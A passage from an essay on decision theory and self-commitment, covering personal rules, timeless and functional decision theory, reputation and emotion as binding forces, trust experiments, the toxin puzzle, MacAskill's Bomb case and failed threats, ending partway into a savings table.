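- **Bright-line:** she accepts no excuses. This keeps a weak-willed person in order on ordinary days, but makes a strong-willed one hold out on very hard days too.
- **Compulsive:** a strong-willed person holds out even on very hard days for fear of seeming weak to herself, while a weak-willed one gives in anyway.

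A compulsive rule can make someone persist when persisting does her more harm than good, as when a runner trains on an injured knee. Bénabou and Tirole predict that this is more likely when her confidence is low and excuses are hard to check. If she can always invent an excuse afterwards, even a genuine one will not fully protect her confidence, so a flexible rule, which allows exceptions, stops working.

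They suggest that the same process lies behind miserliness, overwork and anorexia. A model with two periods is weak support for such a broad claim, but there is some evidence that people guard against their own strictness. Kivetz and Simonson offered people a choice of lottery prizes, and about a quarter preferred a luxury such as a massage to cash of equal or greater value. These people explained that they would only have spent the cash on something like the rent, so they were using the luxury as a commitment device to make themselves indulge.

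The opposite danger is a rule with too many exceptions. Ainslie describes people trying out reasons why today is special until they find one they can believe. In the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile only if at least four choices went together, so someone who persuades herself that only the next two days are like today has no reason to wait. Exceptions are therefore safest when she sets them in advance and can easily check them later. A woman who never drinks on weekdays can exempt public holidays without much risk, but if she exempts hard days at work, she will soon count many days as hard.

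### Timeless decision theory for one person

In timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, an agent also chooses as if she were deciding for every instance of her reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on LessWrong, applied this to one person at different times. He used to buy garlic bread on his way home from class. One day he asked himself whether he would rather immediately have the full effect of never having bought it. He decided he would, and never stopped there again. He went on to lose a lot of weight with rules of this kind, though he acknowledged that most such diets fail and thought his willpower was unusual.

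His question works by removing the delay. If the 10 units came at once, anyone would prefer them to 6 and would not need to group choices. But skipping one snack does not make anyone thin that day. *TDT for Humans*, by the blogger alkjash, encourages readers to try living this way for a week, but objects that following the theory literally takes too much self-deception. The essay gives three reasons why people differ from the agents in the theory.

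People's motives shift. They may act from hunger at one moment and from friendship at another, and a choice made under one motive does not settle what they will do under the next. To escape earlier commitments, they also change which cases they count as similar. Finally, repeating an act makes it easier and weakens their reluctance, including reluctance they would have liked to keep.

alkjash also proposes a weaker version, which is to act as if each decision brought 10% of the value of making the same decision indefinitely. The model behind this is a habit that takes 100 units of willpower on the first day, 90 on the second, 80 on the third and none after the tenth. The essay gives the total as 500 units, but 100 + 90 + … + 10 is 550. The willpower needed also falls by a fixed 10 units a day, not by a tenth of what is left. If each day really were 10% easier than the day before, the eleventh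 would still take about 35 units and the habit would never become effortless. One reader thought 1% was more accurate. If the willpower needed fell by one unit at a time, the habit would take 100 repetitions and 5,050 units.

Readers of the essay objected that today's choice does not fix later ones but only makes similar choices more likely, and that a choice someone stops to think about differs from the many she makes without thinking. The bargain can survive the first objection if the link between choices is strong enough. In the example of 6 now or 10 tomorrow, waiting today loses her 1 unit of present value. Over a series of 30 days, waiting on all 29 later days instead of giving in is worth 7.3 units to her now, so she should wait today if doing so raises her chance of waiting on each later day by at least 14 percentage points. If it raises the chance by only 10 points, the series must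 last about 62 days to justify waiting. Even over 30,000 days, or about 80 years, waiting today must raise the chance by nearly 3 points, so a link of one point would be too weak.

### Whether this derives personal rules

Ainslie's argument has the form of a derivation. If a person discounts hyperbolically, adds up the values of expected rewards, and believes that today's choice affects later ones enough, then today she prefers to wait. This gives an answer to the sceptic who asked why a later self should cooperate with an earlier one. The runner's own preferences at six o'clock give her a reason to get up.

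This reasoning can fit all the main decision theories, but they differ on which links between today's choice and later ones matter. Under CDT, a lapse matters if it causes further lapses, for example by lowering her confidence. Under EDT, it also matters if it merely reveals a weakness she already had. Under FDT, it matters that she will use the same decision procedure tomorrow, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares would deal with the solitary runner. How much this helps a real person depends on how alike her mornings are, and alkjash gives good reasons to doubt that they are alike enough for the strict version.

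None of this determines which rules she will have. She has little reason to refuse a drink on Sunday if she believes it has no bearing on Monday, but if she believes it would ruin the whole week, it may well do so. Both beliefs tend to come true, and Bénabou and Tirole find that the same person could sometimes settle into any of several patterns. The theory therefore implies that a rule can hold without enforcement, but it can only describe which rules people keep, not derive them. It also gives the hitchhiker little reason to pay the driver, because she will probably never need another rescue. She could group paying him with keeping all her other promises, but being stranded in a desert is easy to treat as an exception.

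Another objection is that people do not seem to think like this. Bulley and Schacter (2021), in *Increasing resolution in the mechanisms of resolve*, assume that people do not consistently reason about temptation as if they were bargaining. Someone may refuse a piece of chocolate simply because she thinks even one piece does enough harm, without predicting her later choices. Ainslie allows the bargaining to be vague or implicit. Bulley and Schacter reply that this makes the theory very hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that the person was bargaining without knowing it.

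They propose testing people with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble imagining the future. If people predict their own behaviour by imagining future scenes, these patients should find it hard to begin a new resolution but easier to maintain an established habit. Until someone gets results of this kind, the theory is better supported as advice than as psychology, because a person can decide to treat her choices as test cases even if hardly anyone does so naturally.

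As advice, though, it has a serious risk. If missing the gym once shows that she is someone who doesn't go to the gym, she may give up altogether. One reader of *TDT for Humans* described a spiral of shame and pessimism in which each failure makes the next more likely, and thought that people caught in it first need to learn that one missed session is only one missed session. Psychologists call the slide from a small lapse into full relapse the abstinence violation effect. The bargain explains this well, because her expectation of future success made waiting worthwhile, and once she loses it she is back to comparing 6 with 5. A daily fine avoids this problem because it stays the same size after a lapse.

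Ainslie thinks this is why Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups ask members to resolve to stay sober for only one day at a time. A person who has broken many grand resolutions can still believe in a small one, and keeping it gives her some reason to believe in the next. But the same groups also teach that an alcoholic who takes one drink cannot stop, which makes the first drink more frightening and may make a relapse worse if she takes it. The more a lapse seems to prove, the better it deters her but the more damage it does, so a rule that treats every lapse as a disaster can suit someone who rarely lapses. A person who lapses every few weeks would do better with a more forgiving rule, or with a device that will still work the day after a lapse.

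## The view that reputation and character do the binding

A woman who keeps a resolution to protect her faith in her own willpower has to convince only herself. When she makes a promise, she is also judged by other people, and their judgement affects whether they lend her money, tell her secrets or drive her out of a desert. On this view, people keep their word mostly because they have a deserved reputation for keeping it. But a false reputation for honesty would bring the same help with less sacrifice, so the view also needs an explanation of why others would believe honest people more often than good liars.

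### Repeated dealings

Ordinary decision theory can explain why people keep their word to those they will deal with again. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson published the standard model in 1982 to explain why a chain store might fight one competitor at a loss to scare off the next. Similar reasoning applies to a borrower who will ask a series of lenders for one loan each, if each lender knows how she treated the earlier ones. Suppose a lender gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 1 if she doesn't, so he lends if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to repay. The borrower gets 2 from a loan she keeps, 1 from a loan she repays and nothing if he refuses to lend.

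If everybody knows that the borrower is selfish, nobody lends to her. She would keep the last loan, so nobody would make it. She would then have no reason to repay the loan before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier loan, as it did for the person facing four daily choices.

A little doubt about her character changes this. The last lender will lend only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she is someone who always repays. The lender before him needs only 25%, because even a selfish borrower has some reason to repay him so as to look honest to the last. The required chance halves with each earlier loan, so the first of ten lenders needs only 1 in 1,024. If lenders initially put the chance at 5%, a selfish borrower will certainly repay the first five of the ten loans but might default after that.

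This explanation requires no special theory of choice, but it doesn't cover the last dealing in a series. It therefore doesn't cover the hitchhiker, who deals with the driver only once.

Observers also have to tell dishonesty from bad luck. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models people who sometimes have a real excuse for not doing their share and sometimes only pretend to have one. Under a flexible norm, anyone with a plausible excuse keeps the trust of others, while under a rigid norm anyone who fails to contribute loses it.

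Suppose people give up 0.5 by doing their share, the next person's trust is worth 2, and 40% of false excuses succeed. Under the flexible norm, people do their share only if they value a benefit in the next round at least 42% as much as the same benefit now (0.5 / (0.6 × 2)). Under the rigid norm, 25% is enough, so it also gets opportunists whose patience lies between these figures to do their share. But under the rigid norm, very patient people also contribute in real hardship, when they may give up 2 to bring others only 0.75. "Always keep your promises" can thus be a sensible rule among strangers whose excuses are hard to check, but wasteful among friends.

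### Acting as if everyone knew

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a rule that also covers single encounters. (Consequentialists judge acts only by their results.) He weighs the consequences of each act as usual, except that he pretends choosing it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. Their knowledge extends to the past, so if he considers breaking a promise, he includes the bad effects of the other person having known that he would.

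Suppose a friend lends you her van because you promise to help her move house the following Saturday. Having the van was worth $200 to you, and helping will take effort you value at $60. By Saturday you have already used the van. If staying at home would lose you only $20 worth of goodwill, an ordinary calculation favours breaking the promise. Under Christiano's rule, you also suppose that she would have known you would break it and kept her van. Breaking the promise then loses you $220 in goodwill and use of the van, and saves you $60 of effort, so you help.

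The rule allows you to break a promise in some circumstances. If you wake up on Saturday with appendicitis, you consider whether she would have lent you the van had she known that you would break your promise in a medical emergency. She would have, so you can go to hospital. This is an advantage over a strict rule about promises, which would need a list of exceptions.

Christiano uses an updateless decision theory, and his rule closely resembles one. But he also defends the rule by looking at how people actually form expectations of him. They rely on their past experience with him and with similar people, his reputation, their reasoning about what he is likely to do, and what they infer from his words and body language. He argues that each of these gives him some reason to act with integrity. For example, his act affects his reputation and how people will treat others like him. Since these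 influences together fully account for what people expect, he thinks that pretending his choice fixes their expectations will lead to roughly the same decisions as weighing these reasons.

This accounting is loose because the friend's expectations may come entirely from past experience, which Saturday's choice can't change. The choice can only affect what she and others do next, which may be worth much more or much less to you than the van was. A CDT agent would count only those later effects. Christiano also counts that similar people tend to choose as he does, and that someone reasoning about his decision procedure may have worked out its answer. For someone who rejects those considerations, the rule is a good approximation only when future dealings matter about as much as past ones.

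Christiano suggests that reputation can still deter acts that are unlikely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 5%, people who discover the act may treat it as ten times stronger evidence of bad character, because they take cheating in private especially seriously. The expected damage to reputation would then stay the same. This argument works only if there is some chance of discovery, and the tenfold increase is a guess.

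The word "everyone" causes a different problem. Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, asks what someone following the rule should do when considering whether to hide Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. Christiano answered that the person need not imagine telling the neighbours that he is a dissident, only that he would act subversively if he were one. Hoffman points out that even this was dangerous to reveal, because the regime distrusted anybody who thought independently, including people who agreed with it. As stated, the rule lets any sufficiently violent group determine how dangerous it is to have principles.

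Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment should have almost no moral weight. He suggests separating the relationships, or parts of relationships, in which one wants to reveal information from those in which one needs to conceal it. That seems right, but it requires judging who deserves one's openness before applying the rule. He also describes a kind of integrity that does not depend on an audience. He wants his friends to know he would stand by them even if everyone else in their community abandoned them.

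### When a trustworthy character pays

Topper's condition for when it is better to be someone who pays the driver, (2p − 1)B > pC, applies to any single encounter with a stranger. Here p is the chance that he reads a woman's character correctly, B is the value of his help to her, and C is what she loses by keeping faith with him afterwards. The condition holds when the encounter is worth more to a trustworthy woman than to an untrustworthy one. A trustworthy woman gets his help with probability p and then keeps faith, so the encounter is worth p(B − C) to her. An untrustworthy woman gets his help only when he misreads her, so it is worth (1 − p)B to her.

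If the driver is right 99% of the time about whether the hitchhiker will keep his promise, the value of the driver's help (B) has to be only about 1% more than the cost of keeping the promise (C). An often-quoted figure for people's accuracy at telling lies from truth is 54%. At that accuracy, B must be more than 0.54 / 0.08 = 6.75 times C. The hitchhiker's rescue still easily meets this condition, but most everyday favours between strangers would not.

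The formula compares characters, not acts, so once the stranger has helped her, the woman still needs something that makes her keep faith.

### Feelings that do the work of a contract

The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions fill this gap. According to Collins's 2012 summary of Frank's book *Passions Within Reason*, guilt restrains people from cheating even when they calculate that it would benefit them, and anger makes them punish cheats even when punishment isn't worth the trouble. If the hitchhiker would feel worse about betraying the driver than about losing $1,000, she will pay. Feelings also show in the face and voice, and Frank thought they were hard to fake. An honest person would then face an emotional penalty for breaking her word, and strangers could see that she would.

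*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay on LessWrong, gives natural selection a different role, treating cases like the hitchhiker's as filters that only minds willing to accept a loss can pass. Its main example is parents' care for their children, since genes that build uncaring parents tend to die out. The essay suggests that selection has given people a decision theory that counts benefits their acts do not cause, and that they experience its recommendations as moral duties. It favors this explanation over the view that people simply care about others, because this explanation assumes less about what people value.

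A reader of the essay replied that standard economics is enough, because selection could have changed what people want while they went on deciding by ordinary decision theory. Suppose it gave them a dislike of breaking promises, involuntary signs of lying, and some skill at noticing those signs in others. The hitchhiker then promises to pay, the driver judges from her manner that she means it, and she pays because breaking her word would hurt more than losing the money.

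The reader's explanation seems better for human beings. It would explain why many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and why people sometimes break promises when keeping them means giving up a lot. If breaking her word feels only as bad as losing $300, the hitchhiker will break it and keep her $1,000. But an economist can explain almost any behaviour by assuming a taste for it, so the account needs independent evidence that people dislike breaking promises.

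Impostors are a problem for both explanations. Someone who looked honest and then cheated would do better than an honest person, so her type should spread until looking honest was no longer evidence of being honest. *Passions Within Reason* relies on the difficulty of faking emotion, but Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, note that this difficulty only increases the advantage of any mutation that makes faking easy. They also mention the possibility that deceivers and sceptics keep evolving in response to each other, while most people cooperate and a few exploit them.

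*Emotions as strategic signals* makes the more theoretical objection that Frank's account depends on Gauthier's idea of agents disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition, which it says critics have demolished. This objection matters most if Frank has to show that keeping a promise is rational when the time comes. If guilt changes what the hitchhiker wants, she doesn't need such a disposition, although the problem of impostors remains.

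### Why calculated honesty earns less trust

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* describes a choice between two excellent surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Neither would ever murder a patient for organs, Andrew because he finds murder unthinkable and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would presumably prefer Andrew, since Bob might misjudge the risk or, worse, correctly conclude that in a particular case there was none.

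Bob would therefore attract more patients, and could do more good with his earnings, if he developed a real side constraint, a limit on his actions that he would respect even when he expected a better result from crossing it. The essay applies the same reasoning to integrity in Christiano's sense. Someone who values integrity only for its results might later find an argument for dropping it, so they may do better to value it for itself.

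Readers of the essay asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend, and how he could make such a change irrevocable. One answer to the first question is that people's motives are partly visible, for example in whether they react to a lie with anger or with measured disapproval. The second question is harder, and the essay suggests going along with ordinary moral intuitions instead of overriding them, which should be easy for someone who already has them. But if Bob can still reason his way out of the constraint, patients have reason to distrust him, and acquiring it looks more like making a resolution than signing a contract.

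*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives a precise version of this argument. In each round of the game, before deciding whether to cooperate, one player can check how much she would gain by cheating. The other player sees whether she checked and whether she cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

Suppose cooperation brings each of them 1 per round and, as long as her partner stays, there is a 90% chance of another round, so the relationship is worth 10 to her. If she cheated, she would gain 3 in 90% of rounds and 40 in the other 10%, and her partner would lose 10. If she checks first, she will cheat when the gain is 40, since the relationship is worth only 10 to her. A partner who lets her check therefore expects at best 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 per round and does better to leave.

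If he leaves whenever she checks, checking and then cheating gains her 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.7 on average, which is less than 10. She therefore cooperates without looking, and he has reason to stay. This works because she gives up the information that would tempt her, and it works only if her partner can tell whether she has looked. That is easier with a colleague who asks how long a paper is before agreeing to read it than with one who silently estimates its length.

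Experiments support the claim that people trust those who don't calculate. Hoffman and colleagues cite one in which people read about someone returning a lost wallet and thought better of that person if they hadn't hesitated. *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation* (Levine, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) reports four prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people expected partners who relied on emotion to cooperate more than partners who relied on reason, and were generally right.

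Rule-followers benefit in a similar way. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported in 2016 that people entrusted more money to partners who refused to sacrifice one person to save several than to partners who approved of it. These results favor Andrew over Bob, but they don't show that people could tell Andrew from a Bob who had learned to talk like him.

### How well people read each other

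Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The players could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five similar ones, including three of their own, for a total of 702 participants. Players' odds of predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). Results differed widely between the experiments, and in one of the three new ones players showed no ability to predict their partners' choices.

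Suppose people trust 60% of those who would betray them. If their odds of trusting someone who would keep their word are 2.19 times as high, they trust about 77% of such people. In the single encounter above, being trustworthy then does better than being untrustworthy if 0.77(B − C) is greater than 0.60B, so B must be more than about 4.6 times C. Across the confidence interval, this threshold ranges from about 3.5 to 9.8 times C. In Frank's game, a partner's cooperation was worth $2 and cooperating cost $1, so this accuracy would not have made a cooperative character profitable. It would be more than enough for the hitchhiker, if people judge each other as accurately when their lives are at stake.

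Without promises, the ability may disappear. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and told them about the game only afterwards. The students guessed correctly how the others had treated them 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108.1. In 87% of cases they guessed that the other person had treated them the same way they had treated that person. This is a bigger problem for Frank's theory than for the hitchhiker, because it suggests that a stranger's general character is hard to judge from conversation, whereas the driver has a specific promise to judge.

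A record of past behaviour helps people predict cooperation more than seeing a face does. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked 422 people around the world to predict the choices of 94 students in a repeated game. Those who saw a photograph or a short silent video of each player predicted first-round choices no better than those who were told only whether the player was a man or a woman. Every group predicted second-round choices better after learning what the players had done in the first round. For people who deal with strangers, this favours relying on references and credit histories rather than on the blushes Frank describes.

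### Promises that nobody can check

A promise might also bind someone whose partner will never learn who she is. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this in 2006 with pairs of players. One player could trust the other, who then chose between sharing the gains and keeping more for herself. About two-thirds of the second players shared when they could first send a message, often a promise, compared with fewer than half when they couldn't. Reputation can't explain the difference, because the players remained anonymous.

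The second players might have been keeping their word or only trying not to disappoint someone relying on them. Christoph Vanberg separated these motives in 2008 by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partner had often received a promise too, but from somebody else. Players kept their own promises more often than they honoured those made by others, so giving one's word seems to matter in itself.

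This is the evidence needed to support the account of honour as an ordinary motive. But the experiments involved only a few dollars, and many players still broke their promises. If guilt is as bad for a person as losing a fixed sum of money, she will keep small promises but break large ones, and the driver in the desert is relying on a large one.

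## Whether a commitment should be kept when keeping it no longer pays

Guilt may make the hitchhiker pay the driver, but that leaves open whether she should pay if she feels none and nobody will ever hear about it. The five views disagree most over cases like this, in which an agent had good reason to commit but would now do better to back out. The right answer may depend on whether she is in a position she had already allowed for, something has since happened that she knew was possible, or something has happened that she had never thought of.

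### Four hard cases

In the first group of cases, the agent could have described her current situation in advance. The hitchhiker, for example, has reached the city as planned and now has nothing to gain by paying.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You will then be free to change your mind. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or signing an agreement to give away all your assets if you don't drink.

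Most people would put up with a day's illness for $1 million. But once the money has arrived you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and you know this at midnight, when your intention is scanned. Kavka concluded that forming the intention would be impossible or extremely difficult, because people can't intend whatever they want, just as they can't believe whatever they want. A naive agent would find it easier, because she would sincerely expect to drink. She would pass the scan and then change her mind in the afternoon.

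Threats raise the same problem when they fail. In Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop helping because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if she has to. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If he stops anyway, carrying out the threat will leave her worse off than doing all the work herself.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gave a much grimmer example. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since its rival would probably discover a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, but if it failed, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and there would be conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka argued that it is right to form this intention and wrong to act on it, and that a rational and good agent could not form it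 without first becoming less rational or less good. He thought such situations were rare, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

The last case, Bomb, comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right, and left the box empty if the prediction was Left. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, the predictor explains that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

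### The sum that favours taking the bomb

Before the prediction, the agent could compare two policies for what to do if she sees a bomb. If her policy is to take Right, the predictor will almost certainly foresee this and plant the bomb, and the agent will lose $100. If her policy is to take Left, the predictor will almost certainly leave that box empty, and the agent will lose nothing. Once in a trillion trillion times, she will burn to death. Suppose she considers this as bad as losing $10 billion. Her expected loss from the second policy is then

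$10^10 × 10^−24 = $10^−14,

or a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. Taking Left is the better policy as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 100 million times, so FDT recommends it.

MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT advises. The agent can see the bomb, so the odds of its being there no longer matter. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the one with the best outcome. Here that means paying $100 to stay alive. Schmied reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, called the advice to take Left "insane".

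Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied that taking Left is best by the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its results across all the outcomes this allows. Of a trillion trillion agents with a policy of taking Left, about one burns and the rest save $100 each. MacAskill objected that judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn, so that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found she prefers hummus would still have to choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on information, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy all along. This answers the sandwich example, but it won't satisfy someone who sees the bomb and knows that the other agents' savings do her no good.

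A reader of MacAskill's critique pointed out that the advice also depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill left open. If she saw an empty box, she would have taken Left. The real agent can then infer from the bomb that the predictor made a mistake, and an updateless agent would also take Right. Schmied therefore rewrote the case so that the predictor forecasts what the agent will do if she sees a bomb.

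A bounded agent has a simpler reason to take Right. Suppose that beforehand she gave a one-in-a-million chance to the predictor being a fraud who always plants a bomb. A policy of taking Left would then have had an expected loss of $10,000, so it was never the best policy. She would prefer Left only if she put the chance of fraud below one in 100 million, and nobody could reasonably be that sure of a stranger's honesty. Bomb is still a strong objection to FDT as an account of ideal choice, but it gives little reason to fear that a sensible person who tried to follow FDT would take Left and be killed.

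### What each view advises

| View | Hitchhiker in the city | Toxin | Failed threat | Bomb | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision theory | keep the money | don't drink | back down | Right | what the act will bring about from now on |
| Acting as if committed | pay | drink | carry it out, if the threat was worth the risk | Left | which policy was best beforehand |
| Plans bind (Gauthier's later test) | pay | drink | back down, unless it is part of a policy that pays overall | Right | whether she is better off than with no plan |
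| Bargain with later choices | keep the money, unless she groups it with other promises | don't drink, unless this would weaken other resolutions | back down, unless later resolutions depend on it | Right | what the act makes likely later |
| Reputation and character | pay, if guilt or gossip would be worse than losing $1,000 | don't drink, unless breaking her word to herself would hurt more | carry it out, if others are watching or she is angry enough | Right | what others will think and how she will feel |

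Other versions of the planning view have different implications. On den Hartogh's account, a plan binds a person only if her judgment was better when she made it than it is later, so none of these four plans is necessarily binding.

An FDT agent drinks the toxin because she can foresee at midnight what she will decide in the afternoon. If a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, being willing to drink is worthwhile as long as it raises her chance of passing the scan by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Wapner (2024) modelled the puzzle mathematically in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* and judged the resulting recommendation irrational. That verdict assumes one can judge the drinking separately from the decision that made the money available, and the two sides disagree about whether one can.

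### From a rational commitment to a rational act

The argument for following through is that it is rational to do an act if it was rational to commit to doing it in certain circumstances, those circumstances have now arisen, and the agent has learned nothing that shows the commitment was a mistake.

Gauthier defended this step with a story about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and will have no reason to help in return. If he judges every act only by its later effects, he can't sincerely promise to help, and he has to harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes with it, counting both the opportunities it opens up and the acts it leads to. An act is then rational if it comes from a rational way of deliberating,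 even when another act would have better results from that point on.

He also compared deciding to drink the toxin with using an elaborate device. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the $1 million would be worth the bad night and the illness. Deciding to drink would get you the same money without the bad night. Someone who judges an act only by its later effects can agree that the decision would be useful and still deny that drinking is rational. Gauthier replied that she would have to get around her own rationality to get the money.

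Writers on nuclear deterrence disagreed about the same step. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) wrote that Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis treated making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions, whereas Dworkin and Gauthier held that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no further justification.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who saw him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Before the robber leaves, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational even though it led him to burn the manuscripts, which was irrational and did nothing to help. MacAskill treats the hitchhiker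 similarly. He suggests that CDT can be used to assess dispositions as well as acts, and that by its standards she should be the sort of person who pays, even though paying is irrational.

Parfit adds that Gauthier's argument would show at most that it is useful to believe that keeping such commitments is rational. A demon could reward people for believing that rational agents must wear pink bow ties, but the reward wouldn't make the belief true.

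The best answer is that the drug and the demon differ from the driver. The man would have been just as safe if he had taken the drug and then lain quietly on the floor, so burning the manuscripts was only a side effect. The driver helps because he predicts payment, so a hitchhiker who will keep the money can't reliably get the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction. They agree that it would be unfair to judge a theory by how it does against a predictor who rewards only people who choose options in alphabetical order. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides.

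This answer shows that one can accept the step from commitment to follow-through without approving of the burnt manuscripts. It doesn't show that CDT is wrong, because a CDT agent can still point out that the driver has already made his prediction. But the view that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, even though paying is irrational, is awkward as advice, because if she believes that paying is irrational, she still needs guilt, habit or a contract to make her pay.

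The answer is also weaker when the prediction doesn't depend on how the person decides. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. If the driver rescued the hitchhiker because she was Scottish and Scots usually pay, her decision would have played no part in his forecast, and on the natural reading of FDT she could keep the money. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictions are like this. He also doubts that there is a sharp line between a predictor and a mere correlation, or that there is always a fact about whether two processes follow the same procedure. For example, a calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer may be doing a different calculation, or it may come from a country where that sign means "plus". These objections matter more for human beings than Bomb does, because people usually predict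 one another from a mixture of reputation, type and manner.

### Threats that have failed

Gauthier once defended carrying out failed threats but changed his mind. Suppose the farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair unless her neighbour shares the upkeep. Compared with doing all the upkeep herself, sharing it would leave her 10 better off, and letting the lane fall into disrepair would leave her 40 worse off. If the threat has a 90% chance of working, its expected value beforehand is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5. If her neighbour would detect a bluff, an updateless agent makes the threat and carries it out if it fails.

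By 1994 Gauthier thought this ignored what the threat's failure shows. Under his later test the farmer should back down, like the union whose strike threat has failed, because carrying out her threat to let the lane go would leave her 40 worse off than if she had never made it. A farmer who receives help with his harvest should help in return, as he promised, because the promise has worked as he hoped.

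A general policy can change the result. Suppose a firm threatens to answer every price cut by its competitors, and the figures are the same as for the lane. In 20 threats it can expect 18 successes and two failures, for a total of 180 − 80 = +100. The firm can carry out both failed threats and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, so carrying them out passes the test.

An apocalyptic threat, as Gauthier calls it, still fails the test. Suppose a threat has a 99.95% chance of gaining 10 and a 0.05% chance of leading to a loss of 10,000. Its expected value beforehand is about +5, but a single failure would wipe out the gains from 1,000 successes. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent could not sincerely make such a threat, whereas updateless choice allows it. His limit seems wise for people who can't estimate small risks precisely, because if the true chance of success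 were 99.85%, the expected value would be about −5.

Counting past gains can justify absurd choices, though. Parfit imagines making himself ignore all threats so that a companion on a desert island can't enslave him. This disposition once saved his life. A rescue party has now landed, so he no longer needs it, but the companion threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. It would be absurd to refuse and die because refusing had been useful in the past. The firm should also ask whether its policy will still be profitable. If it is closing next week, last year's successes are no reason to start a price war. Parfit concedes that the appeal to past gains is more attractive for promises, where it makes sense to talk of honouring a commitment.

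### When something foreseeable has happened

Some commitments turn out badly because of a risk that the agent knew about. In another of Gauthier's harvest examples, exchanging help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, or 6.4 on average, while working alone is worth 5. He would like to promise to return the help only if he is lucky. But his neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, nothing if he doesn't, and 9 by working alone. The conditional promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, so he will help only if the promise is unconditional.

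If the farmer is unlucky, keeping his promise will leave him with nothing, which is worse than the 5 he could have had alone. By Gauthier's test, he should then break it, so he can't sincerely make it. Again a policy can help, because someone who makes many such promises can expect the good outcomes to outweigh the bad ones. An updateless agent can make even a single promise of this kind, which is an advantage when other people won't accept exceptions.

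A person who commits only to herself doesn't have to convince anyone else that she will keep the commitment, but she has to allow for real emergencies without giving herself an excuse to break it. Economists call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. It explains why a penalty for breaking a commitment can be better than a device that makes breaking it impossible.

Suppose a saver gets 10 in later benefits if she leaves her money alone. Withdrawing it is worth 8 in an ordinary month and 20 in an emergency, such as needing a car repaired to get to work. One month in ten has an emergency. With beta at 0.7, the later 10 feels like 7, so without a device she always withdraws. An immediate penalty of 2 for withdrawing reduces the 8 to 6 and the 20 to 18. She then leaves the money alone in ordinary months but can still use it in an emergency.

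| Arrangement | Ordinary month | Emergency | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
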